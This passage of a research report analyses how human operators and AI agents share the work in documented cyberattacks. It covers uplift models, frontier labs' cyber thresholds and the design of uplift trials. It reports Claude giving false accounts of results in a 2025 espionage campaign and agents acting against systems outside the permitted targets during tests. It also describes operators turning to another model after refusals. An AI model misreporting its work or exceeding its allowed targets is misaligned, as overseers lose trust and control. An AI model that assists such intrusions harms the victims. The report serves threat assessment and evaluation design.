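Attackers have good reasons to supervise their agents. SOC Prime reports that automated configuration changes led to accidental network outages in Gambit's cases. An outage alerts the victim, perhaps before the attacker has what they came for. Agents can also be noisy, as the one at Hugging Face was. But this evidence doesn't show that fear of such accidents led any attacker to take over from an agent.

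How much an attacker cares about being noticed presumably depends on their goal. A spy may need to stay hidden for months. A thief emptying a database in three hours has less to lose from being noticed, and an extortionist will contact the victim anyway. More reliable models would make fewer mistakes, but each mistake would do the attacker as much harm as before, so spies may keep approving their agents' steps long after thieves and extortionists have stopped.

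The number of targets also affects how much a person can review. Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers the cost of each attack, which makes marginal targets worthwhile and encourages "higher-volume, lower-touch operations". A person would need 15 hours to spend half an hour on each of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets. Spending even one minute on each of the 650,000 systems that UAT-10147 scanned would take about 10,800 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. At that scale, anyone approving the first steps has to approve them for thousands of targets at once.

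### Turning stolen data into money

People handled the money-making stage in several unrelated operations. GTG-50020 took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. ShinyHunters affiliates posted a technology provider's data on a public website to pressure it to pay. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes agents that produced nearly 80 modules of attack software, which their operator later used to deploy ransomware and steal data. Those agents had finished their job, so the operator's return was closer to a planned handoff than to help with a problem they couldn't solve.

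Agents can probably handle both sales and extortion negotiations, since Claude had already helped set extortion demands in 2025. Small, repeated sales are easy to automate, even without an AI agent. For example, one ShinyHunters affiliate sold stolen payment-card records through an online shop that customers reached from a messaging app, and a shop like that doesn't need an agent to take orders. But an operator might well want to write the messages in a million-dollar negotiation personally, because one bad message could lose the whole sum.

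Better models could handle more of the correspondence, but they are unlikely to eliminate the need for a person, since someone has to receive the money and most attackers would want to control where it goes.

### How strong the evidence is

The ratings in this table apply to the usual outcome, not to whether the obstacle exists. "High" means at least three unrelated operations show the outcome. "Medium" means two do, or one does in detailed records. "Low" means the outcome is unknown or mainly inferred.

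| Obstacle | Best evidence | Forced or chosen | Usual outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed passwords | Login attempts at the Monterrey water utility | Forced | The attempt ends or the attacker tries another target; one possible takeover | Low |
| Second factors and identity checks | The compromised FortiGate devices required only a password | Forced, if they stop the agent | Unknown | Low |
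| Strong defences | The FortiGate attacker's notes | Forced | Redirection to softer targets | Medium |
| Unfamiliar systems | The FortiGate notes, compared with the ShinyHunters intrusions | Forced | Redirection if a low-skilled person must adapt the plan; otherwise the agent often adapts | Medium |
| Doubtful results | Claude's false reports in the 2025 espionage campaign | Partly forced | A person reviews the results, though software now does some of the checking | Medium |
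| Choices of aim | Anthropic's 2026 cases | Chosen | A person sets the aim and agents help rank the options | High |
| Refusals | The BOSSAI and Mexican campaigns | Forced by the developer's rules | The operator turns to another model | Medium |
| Account bans | 832 banned Claude accounts | Forced by the provider | Unknown | Low |
| Wish to control risk | GTG-1002's three approval points | Chosen | Approval gate | Low, because the motive is an inference |
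| Turning data into money | GTG-50020, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Sophos ransomware case | Mostly chosen | A person sells the data, extorts the victim or deploys the ransomware | High |

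## What human involvement does to uplift estimates and threat models

An agent that still needs a person can multiply what that person achieves. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled intruder 40 hours by hand, but only eight when an agent does the rest. The intruder can now attempt five break-ins in the time one used to take. In general, if people must do a share h of the work, each person's output can grow by a factor of at most 1/h. Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10–20% of the effort in GTG-1002's 2025 espionage campaign, which would allow at most 5 to 10 times as much output per person.

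This limit assumes that the agent creates no extra work. But Anthropic found that the group had to validate all the results Claude claimed. If such checking added four hours to the eight in the example, the gain would fall from 5 to about 3.3. The limit also assumes that the person's share of the work takes as long as before. If the agent's summaries cut the original eight hours to four, the gain would rise to 10.

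h also depends on the size of the campaign, because some human work happens only once. As an invented example, suppose that building the software around an agent takes 200 hours, that each target then needs one hour of human attention, and that the same job takes 40 hours per target by hand. With 30 targets, the human share is 19% and the limit is about 5. With 1,000 targets and the same agent, the share is 3% and the limit is 33. A percentage from one campaign is therefore a poor guide to a larger one.

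### Why the timed examples give a wider range

Anthropic's two timed examples from the same campaign seem to allow much more than a tenfold gain. One person can keep up with six runs at a time if each one-hour run needs ten minutes of review, and with 120 if each four-hour run needs only two minutes.

Most of this spread comes from pairing the shortest runs with the longest reviews, and the longest runs with the shortest reviews. The figure of 120, for example, requires an operator who can judge four hours of an agent's work in two minutes. But a longer run probably gives the reviewer more to read. If short runs went with short reviews and long runs with long ones, the range across both examples would narrow to 18–30 runs per operator. This narrower range is a guess, because Anthropic didn't publish which review went with which run.

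Even 18 to 30 is well above 5 to 10, partly because the two calculations compare different things. The 1/h limit compares a person who has an agent with the same person working by hand. The number of runs per operator compares the person's minutes with the agent's hours, and leaves out how long the job would have taken by hand. At the midpoint of Anthropic's first example, a run takes two and a half hours and its review takes six minutes, so one operator could keep up with 25 runs at once. The gain is 100 if a person would have needed ten hours to do the same work, but only 10 if a person would have ignored most of what the agent scanned and finished in an hour.

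The 10–20% probably also includes work that Anthropic didn't time, such as choosing targets. The runs-per-operator figures also assume that the operator always has another run to review. GTG-1002 had roughly thirty targets, so an operator who could oversee 120 runs would have needed about four runs per target to stay busy. The 5 to 10 is the safer estimate for the whole campaign. The larger numbers estimate how many runs one person might review if the other work were done and there were always enough runs.

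### A chain of stages

Both calculations count work done, but an attacker cares about attacks that succeed. An intrusion usually has to get through several stages in a row. Suppose an agent passes a stage with probability p, and when it fails, a person rescues the stage with probability r. The stage then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r, and the probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these terms across all stages.

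The table shows the result for five stages, with the same p and r at each. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that a person rescues a failed stage (r) | Overall success if p = 0.8 | Overall success if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% |

With the weaker agent, an expert who can rescue nine in ten failures succeeds almost three times as often as a novice who can rescue none. With the better agent, the expert succeeds only about a quarter more often. Better agents therefore help novices more than experts, at least in success per attempt.

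In real campaigns, some stages are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of four stages but only a 30% chance of passing a fifth. Alone, it completes all five 24% of the time. If a person can rescue nine in ten of its failures at the hard stage, but none elsewhere, that rises to 76%. So an attacker with a single skill can matter as much as an all-round expert if the agent lacks that skill. The operator in the Mexican campaign, who broke into some networks by hand, may have been such an attacker.

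The value of r depends on the target and the operator's choices as well as on skill. A well-patched server may stop the person for the same reason it stopped the agent, so r is close to zero for everyone. An operator who could rescue a stage may also decide not to, because rescues take time. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the agent stalls about once per attempt on average. Suppose the operator spends ten minutes approving each attempt and two hours on each rescue. In a 40-hour week, an operator who rescues every stall can make about 19 attempts and succeed in 17, while one who abandons every stalled attempt can make 240 and succeed in about 79.

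Interchangeable victims may help explain why published accounts contain so few cases of a human taking over from the agent. If one victim is as good as another, even an expert has little reason to finish what the agent could not. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry can't switch to another target, so takeovers should be more common in espionage than in mass theft. There are too few published cases to test this.

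### What the attacker could do without AI

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean high uplift, because the attacker might have succeeded anyway. The next table adds an invented baseline to the chain model. Both attackers use the weaker agent, which lets each make ten times as many attempts.

| | Novice (r = 0) | Expert (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt without AI | 3% | 60% |
| Success per attempt with the agent | 33% | 90% |
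| Attempts per month, without and with | 2 and 20 | 2 and 20 |
| Successes per month, without and with | 0.06 and 6.6 | 1.2 and 18 |
| Ratio | 110 | 15 |
| Additional successes per month | 6.5 | 16.8 |

The novice has a much larger ratio, but the expert adds more than twice as many successful attacks. Which matters more to society depends on how many novices and experts there are, since three of these novices would together add more attacks than one expert. If the novice's baseline were 1% instead of 3%, the ratio would be 330, but the number of extra victims would hardly change. Ratios for novices are therefore very sensitive to a baseline that nobody has measured well.

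The published cases don't include these baselines. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. It judges that a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement about staffing from investigators who saw the activity, but it doesn't show what these people would have done without Claude. Some might have recruited help, and others might have attacked fewer or easier targets.

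The 1/h limit also applies only to increases in scale. It doesn't apply when an agent gets an operator into a kind of system they could never have entered alone, because the operator had no earlier output to multiply.

### A novice who cannot rescue the agent

When an attacker's r is near zero, success depends entirely on how far the agent gets by itself. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) fit this threat model best, because they often left the agent to work out systems they didn't understand. The FortiGate attacker also could not rescue a failed step, but in that case the model wrote the plans and the attacker carried them out. Although the case is good evidence of what happens when r is low, it is weak evidence of what the same person could have done with a capable agent.

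GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist, developed an attack with Claude and used it to exploit a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced threats, but it doesn't separate the operator's ideas from the model's, so the operator may have been a competent person whom the agent made faster.

Attackers in this threat model can do a lot of damage even with a modest success rate. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations, which the chain model would count as one success.

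The person in such a campaign gives permission and chooses the target but doesn't help the agent get past obstacles, so their presence should not reassure anyone. Victims depend on the agent's own failures for protection, and its failure rate can fall with the next model release.

### An expert who supervises many agents

An expert operator can step in when an agent fails but has limited time. GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 all fit this description, though GTG-10007's operators included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic argues that two shortages used to limit cyber operations: working exploits and people skilled enough to use them. GTG-10007 used agents to address both, by looking for new flaws and working inside networks.

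Experts may contribute more by improving a workflow than by rescuing individual attacks. When the operator of GTG-20006 refined the instructions behind a workflow, the change could help every later run. In the chain model, raising p from 0.8 to 0.85 lifts unaided success from 33% to 44%, or about 12 more successes in every 100 attempts. A single rescue adds at most one. An analyst who counts only takeovers would miss this contribution and might conclude that the expert hardly mattered.

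The human share is also easiest to misread in this threat model. When it falls from 10% to 5% of a campaign's work, the limit on each person's output doubles, from 10 to 20 times what they could do alone, even though the added danger sounds slight. This matters because skilled people are scarce, and a group of ten can now do what previously took twenty.

### An unattended system aimed at easy targets

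Google's exploit_agent and the unsupervised workflow run by GTG-50020 come closest to an attack with r set to zero by design. Google's September case of credential theft is similar, though a person seems to have gained the first access. Such a system can find victims even if it succeeds very rarely. At a hypothetical success rate of 0.2%, it would break into 20 of 10,000 targets. Having a person on call would add little, because most of the other 9,980 targets would have no weakness worth that person's time.

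The uplift from a fully autonomous attack should be measured against ordinary automation, which could attack thousands of systems long before language models existed. If an agent breaks into 20 of 10,000 systems and a conventional tool would have broken into 15, the agent adds five victims, and its success rate is only about 1.3 times the tool's. A fully autonomous attack can therefore provide less uplift than one in which a person approves every step.

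Mittelsteadt and colleagues explain that agents may nevertheless change this kind of attack by adapting to each system. Conventional worms and networks of hijacked computers do the same thing everywhere, so a single patch or detection rule can stop them all. GTG-50020 showed limited adaptation when it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic reports that the group found one approach that worked and repeated it against all of them, with slight changes for each. The attacks had so much in common that defenders could still have learned from the first victim. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the campaign a person directed.

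### Will the human role keep slowing attackers down?

Some analysts think the need for human help will keep limiting AI-enabled attacks. Others think attackers involve humans by preference, or only until models improve. In the chain model, they disagree mostly about p. If agents keep failing at some stage against well-defended networks, serious attacks will still be limited by the supply of people who can get them past it. That limit weakens as p approaches 1, because r then has little effect on whether an attack succeeds.

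The need for human involvement may continue to limit the uplift attackers get from agents. Anthropic called the false results in GTG-1002's campaign an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking results takes human time, and more agents produce more results to check. The BOSSAI operator had twelve agents and could not always keep up with their output. People also still chose the targets in most of the 2026 cases, even when they left nearly all the technical work to agents.

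Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that AI invents findings because the technology is immature, and that the problem is fading fast. They cite the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws flooded software projects that pay for reports of real ones. According to curl's developers, the problem seemed to have gone by 2026, and more reports contained confirmed flaws than before AI arrived.

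The curl experience supports the view that agents make fewer false technical claims, although people may discard an agent's worst findings before sending a report, so better reports could partly reflect better human filtering. It provides little evidence about whether agents can judge which stolen files a spy would want, because a flaw in published code is easier to confirm than the value of a stolen file.

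Evidence from the newest models is stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first to do so. The Astra models also finished Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, without human help. The network had no security team, and most documented attackers use much weaker models, but neither fact is a reason to expect that the need for human help will keep limiting attacks. Open models have been months behind the leading ones, and a security team makes intrusion harder for humans too.

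The view that attackers involve humans mainly by preference is based on cases like GTG-50020, which ran attacks without the human approval that GTG-1002 had required. While it lasts, a preference arguably slows an attacker as much as an inability to work without humans would. Spy agencies, for example, may keep requiring approval for years because they fear exposure. But a preference is a less reliable limit than an inability, because a group can drop it overnight without a better model.

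Human involvement may limit profit for longer than it limits other aspects of a campaign. If a criminal insists on negotiating each ransom personally and spends five hours on each victim, they can extort only eight victims in a 40-hour week, however many networks their agents enter. Further break-ins would add stolen data but no income, unless the criminal sells the data in bulk or lets an agent negotiate. The limit therefore applies to ransoms that the criminal negotiates, and may never affect a thief who resells passwords.

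On balance, the evidence suggests that humans step in on technical work because agents can't yet do it, and on most other work because operators prefer it that way. Today's limits still matter, because if novices fail at the hard stages for another year, defenders can use that time to fix the easy ones.

### What the companies' cyber thresholds cover

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that all its member firms had published frameworks naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and testing thresholds for these threats could be difficult. The two most common thresholds it found cover help to novices and attacks without human intervention, so an expert with twenty agents falls between them.

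| Framework | Cyber threshold | Agent with a human helper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating them | Probably covered, though the wording is disputed |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Not covered if the model needs the person |
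| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Covered if the added harm is large enough |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | None | Left to a separate compliance framework |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says its thresholds describe what a model might help someone do as well as what it might do alone. But both examples in the High cyber threshold involve automation: running whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and finding and exploiting useful flaws. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work.

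The objection is fair if the threshold requires automation. But the phrase "including by" in the threshold suggests that automation is only one way to remove a bottleneck. On that reading, an agent that lets each skilled operator do ten times as much should qualify, because the shortage of operators is one of the main bottlenecks. The company would still have to decide how large a gain counts, because the threshold has no number for this.

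OpenAI's biological thresholds specify who the model would be helping more clearly than the cyber thresholds do. The High biological level concerns meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background, and one route to the Critical level is enabling an expert to develop a new threat. The cyber thresholds mention neither novices nor experts, so an evaluator could test the model alone without considering who might work with it.

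Whether a handoff is forced or chosen matters for OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so an operator's choice to approve each step shouldn't exclude a model that could have continued alone. A model that stalls and needs a person's help to continue would not meet the requirement to work "without human intervention". OpenAI later described the threshold more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed guidance on one step in ten would meet this description but not the original one.

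Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, but at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. The framework puts the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction in a separate research category, Long-range Autonomy, which has no threshold levels. These rules may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence.

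Google DeepMind's threshold, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), depends on how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, regardless of whether an agent or a person carries out each step. All three threat models could therefore count. But the threshold is vague. It doesn't define "sufficient uplift" or specify the attacker, whereas the framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies people with low to medium resources. An evaluator who assumed an expert attacker could reach a different answer from one who assumed a novice.

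Google also has lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. It has defined them for those weapons and for some risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for cyber, where many published campaigns would probably fall between significant and severe. OpenAI likewise reserves its thresholds for extreme outcomes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Partial autonomy could make ordinary cybercrime much more common without a single attack on that scale.

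None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers cyber offence. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law. That framework sorts capabilities into tiers. Someone who read only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that the company had no process for cyber risk.

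Yet one of the policy's biological thresholds accounts for human involvement better than any of the cyber thresholds in the table. It is met if a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A cyber version could cover agents that replace the skilled intruder a group would otherwise need. An agent that still waited for approval before every break-in would meet that threshold if the person approving it no longer had to know how to break in.

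## How evaluations could measure an agent and a person together

An agent tested alone can score well but fail at the most important step, and its score won't show how often a person could help it past that step. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared security testers working with an agent to the agent alone on the same simulated company network. The agent alone earned 76 points for the weaknesses it found and demonstrated, while the assisted testers averaged 66. But it never got from the outward-facing part of the network to the internal part, which 13 of the 20 assisted testers reached.

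A trial of people with a chatbot also misses partial autonomy, because the person still has to carry out every step. RAND, an American research organisation, ran such a trial for AISI, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while a person did little more than deal with frozen processes.

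To measure partial autonomy, an evaluator has to let the agent do the work, let a person step in, and record what that person contributes.

### Tests that supply hints

The easiest way to include a person's help in an evaluation is to write it in advance. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) broke each of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions into a series of intermediate questions. An agent attempted each puzzle once without the questions and once with them, and the difference in its success on the final question shows how much the guidance helped.

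The guidance helped some models and not others. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 7.5% to 15%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%. Claude's fall amounts to one puzzle out of 40, so it could easily be chance. Some of the gains may have come from extra steps. Agents had 15 steps per puzzle without guidance and five per question with it, so a puzzle with five questions allowed 25 steps.

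*Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Bakker and Hastings, 2025) describes a simpler test, in which GPT-4o attempted 25 beginner-level challenges. The model solved 18 alone and two of the other seven after minimal hints.

Whoever writes a hint already knows the solution, but an operator in a real campaign has to work out why the agent is stuck. A novice may not be able to do this. Hints written in advance may also address a step the agent had no trouble with.

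*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how much skill a helper needs, though for programming rather than hacking. In one condition, a researcher stepped in only when the agent hit a procedural failure, and gave no help with the reasoning. The best agent solved 3 of 450 tasks alone and 13 with this minimal help. Programmers solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 with an agent, so people probably contributed mostly reasoning, not just restarts of a stuck program. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose problems that agents could not solve alone, so their results don't show how often agents need people on ordinary tasks. They also acknowledge that better agents may come to solve some of these problems unaided.

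### Trials with people

Few published trials cover offensive cyber work. Besides the RAND trial and the one by Yu and colleagues, there are two studies of hacking competitions. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues observed a 24-hour university contest and ran agents on the same puzzles. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box.

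| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | With and without chatbots, assigned by chance | On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users | Most differences were not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 pairs matched by experience | With and without an agent, assigned by chance within each pair | 13 of 20 assisted testers reached the internal network, against 3 of 20 unassisted | One network, one model and a single run of the agent alone |
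| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors, mostly undergraduates | People with a chat assistant, and agents alone | The best agent would have come second in the contest | No group without AI |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams, 120 of them with AI agents | With and without agents, not assigned by chance | Experienced teams gained, while less skilled teams did worse | The two sets of teams may have differed in other ways |

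The studies differ on who benefits most. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical users. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical users. In the Hack The Box contest, AI helped experienced teams more. RAND's design is stronger because it assigned AI access at random, but its estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. Hack The Box, which titled its report on the contest *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

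A person can also hold the AI back. Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context were often the main obstacle for competitors, whereas autonomous agents outperformed most human teams. Participants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience did well, while some who knew more about hacking but had little AI experience solved few puzzles. A trial that sorts people only by hacking skill could therefore misjudge who can help an agent.

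The most interesting comparison in Yu and colleagues' study is between the assisted testers and the agent alone, but the agent was run only once. An agent that got inside as often as the assisted testers did, 65% of the time, would still fail a single run about one time in three. The study also had almost no beginners. In each group of 20, only one tester was in the lowest category of experience, and even that category required practical project work.

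None of these randomised trials gave novices an agent. Sperisen and colleagues infer from their retest that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible because the researchers' prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, but the researchers had just run a trial on those challenges.

Biology has more trials of this kind, and their designs are useful for planning cyber trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI. They registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging success did not know which group each participant was in. Only nine participants completed the full series of tasks, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. Because the researchers had also recorded intermediate steps, they could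 still see that participants with AI tended to get further. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts, novices alone, models alone and novices with models. A cyber trial needs those four groups plus experts with AI.

### A design for closed ranges

A fuller design would test five setups on the same cyber range: novices alone, novices with an agent, experts alone, experts with an agent, and the agent alone. Comparing results with and without the agent would measure its uplift to novices and to experts. Comparing novices with the agent to the agent alone would measure what a novice adds. If experts with the agent do no better than novices with it, expertise gives no advantage to people using the agent on that range.

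Only authorised evaluators should run such a trial, on a range with no route to outside systems. When agents reached the live internet in the July test, AISI counted 19 actions against outsiders. Human supervision is not enough to prevent this. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 assisted testers went outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 unassisted testers. Yu and colleagues recommend using technical controls to enforce the limits.

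Evaluators would also have to reset the range between runs, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on progress a different model had left.

An agent may work for hours before it gets stuck, so experts who watched whole runs would waste most of their time. Evaluators could instead save the state of the range and the agent's memory at each stall, then give identical copies to a novice and an expert and let the agent continue alone in a third. If the agent recovers alone, it didn't need help. Differences between helpers would be easier to see than in separate runs because everyone starts from the same stall. But a helper who joins halfway has to read up on what has happened, so evaluators would still need some complete runs to measure human time fairly.

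### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per run | Count approvals, new directions, corrections and steps done by hand separately | Cautious people intervene more, and a run that goes well offers more occasions to do so |
| Human minutes | Include reading, deciding, typing and checking, but not waiting | People may read while the agent works |
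| Length of unaided work | Count the range's steps between interventions, as well as the hours | A faster agent looks less independent if only hours count |
| Success after intervention | Take the share of stalled runs that succeed with help, and subtract the share of identical copies that succeed without it | The result depends on how much extra time both copies get |
| Least skill needed to help | Find the least skilled group whose help rescues a set share of stalls, such as half | A different set share could give a different answer |

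The number of interventions means little by itself. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 interventions, ranging from 8 to 182 per tester. Testers gave direction in 48% of them, gave approval in 17%, and corrected an error in only 4%. People who intervened more tended to score higher, but they may have intervened more because their runs were going well. Of two testers with about the same amount of model input and output, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used the model about three times as much.

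Results per minute of human time are more informative than human minutes alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used this measure for a defensive task, sorting reports of suspicious emails. Analysts with Microsoft's agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as analysts without it. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, but the measure would work equally well for completed runs on a cyber range.

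The minutes should include time spent checking claims. In the study by Yu and colleagues, experts rejected about 105 of the 411 weaknesses reported by assisted testers and about 27 of the 139 reported by the others. With assistance, the error rate rose only from about 19% to 26%, but the number of bad claims nearly quadrupled. The study's reviewers did this checking, whereas an attacker would have to do it alone or act on false results.

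The minimum skill a person needs to help the agent is the measure most relevant to threat models, and probably the hardest to guess from a log. In two of Yu and colleagues' runs, the same agent reported that it had run out of options. One tester chose to continue, and the agent later reached the internal network. The other tester accepted the agent's assessment and stopped. Choosing to continue may not have required any expertise, but an evaluator who saw only the stall might have concluded that the agent needed a specialist.

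### Two agents with the same score

Suppose evaluators run two agents 100 times each. Each agent finishes 40 runs without human help and stalls once in each of the other 60. The numbers here are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished without help | 40 | 40 |
| Stalls that a novice or an expert can resolve | 50 | 5 |
| Stalls that only an expert can resolve | 5 | 50 |
| Stalls that neither can resolve | 5 | 5 |
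| Runs finished with a novice's help | 90 | 45 |
| Runs finished with an expert's help | 95 | 95 |

The two agents would score the same if tested alone or in a trial that recruited only experts, but a novice finishes twice as many runs with agent A as with agent B. If novices could finish 5 runs in 100 without an agent, agent A would add 85 and agent B would add 40.

In the chain model, the novice's chance of rescuing a stalled stage is 83% with agent A and 8% with agent B, so it depends on the agent as well as the person. A novice would find it hard to help an agent that gives up without explaining why, but might only need to answer a question if the agent asks a clear one. A developer could make an agent much more useful to novices by improving how it explains its problems, and its unaided score would not change.

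### Expert time, small samples and early help

AISI calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, but says they are time-consuming and expensive. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of novices can complete an attack alone and 28% can with an agent. This 18-point difference is as large as the one RAND reported for novices on the easiest attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, evaluators would need roughly 70 people in each group. Testing both novices and experts, with and without the agent, would require four groups. If each person worked eight hours, the study would take about 2,240 hours, half of them from experts.

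Many trials are much smaller. The human studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, include trials with eight and ten participants. A trial of that size can miss even a large effect, so a finding of "no evidence of uplift" may reflect the small sample more than the model. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), researchers should state what a small trial does and does not have the statistical power to show.

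*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description, not statistical tests. This is partly right for handoffs, because closely observing twenty stalls could show which kinds of help work. But a company deciding whether a model crosses a threshold needs to know how often they work, and twenty stalls would give only a rough answer.

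Helpers can also spoil the measurement by stepping in too early. In 46% of the interventions that Yu and colleagues recorded, the agent had not paused for a response. Some of those interventions kept the agent within its limits, and others may have ended a stall or done work that the agent could have done itself. Evaluators could ask helpers to wait for a set time, but that would hide how people naturally supervise an agent. Saved copies work better because the agent can continue alone in one copy while the helper acts in another.

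People in the control group, who work without the agent, may still use other AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and the paper lists the control group's easy access to AI among the main problems. An isolated range makes this easier to prevent, but evaluators would still have to decide which search tools the control group may use, because many search engines now include AI.

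### Results that age

The RAND trial began in September 2025, and RAND published it on 28 May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues' retest followed four weeks later. Anyone who had read only the first publication would have badly underestimated what a novice could do that summer.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled between the start of the RAND trial and its publication. Some models also change during a study, so participants in the same group use different versions.

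Users also improve. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few years of practice. A trial of first-time users measures only how well they do today, but a developer about to release a model also needs to know how well they would do with that practice.

Evaluators don't have to repeat everything for each new model. Results for people without AI should stay valid for longer, provided the range and the participants' backgrounds remain similar. Evaluators could first run the new agent alone, then recruit people only for the stages where it still stalls. They would need to repeat the agent-only run for each model because a new agent may get stuck in different places.

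### How much to publish

A detailed account of where agents stall and what gets them moving again would help attackers. Researchers already withhold a lot of information. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial concerns, and published studies often omit important details of their methods.

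Too much secrecy is also a problem, because outsiders can't judge a result without knowing how difficult the tasks were or who took part. Evaluators could publish the number and background of participants, the broad stage at which each attempt stalled, how many minutes people spent, and the success rates with their margins of error. They could share the logs and the details of each obstacle only with the developer and vetted reviewers. Attackers might use even a success rate to choose the most helpful model, so evaluators could combine results from several models in a public report or delay it until the developer has strengthened its safeguards.

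### Why California stopped counting disengagements

Regulators have already tried to judge self-driving cars by how often people step in. California required companies testing them to report each "disengagement", when the car left autonomous mode or a test driver took over. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest rate any company achieved fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019.

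The takeover rate depends on the roads a company chooses and how cautious its drivers are, as well as on the technology's progress. Suppose one company's drivers take over 100 times in a million miles, but only five of those takeovers are necessary. Another company's drivers take over 20 times in the same distance, and 15 are necessary. The first company looks five times worse by this measure, although its cars needed help a third as often.

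California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) never intended the reports to compare companies. When it released the last full year of figures, the DMV explained that they also left out simulations and cars operated under commercial permits. It dropped the reporting requirement in rules adopted in April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.

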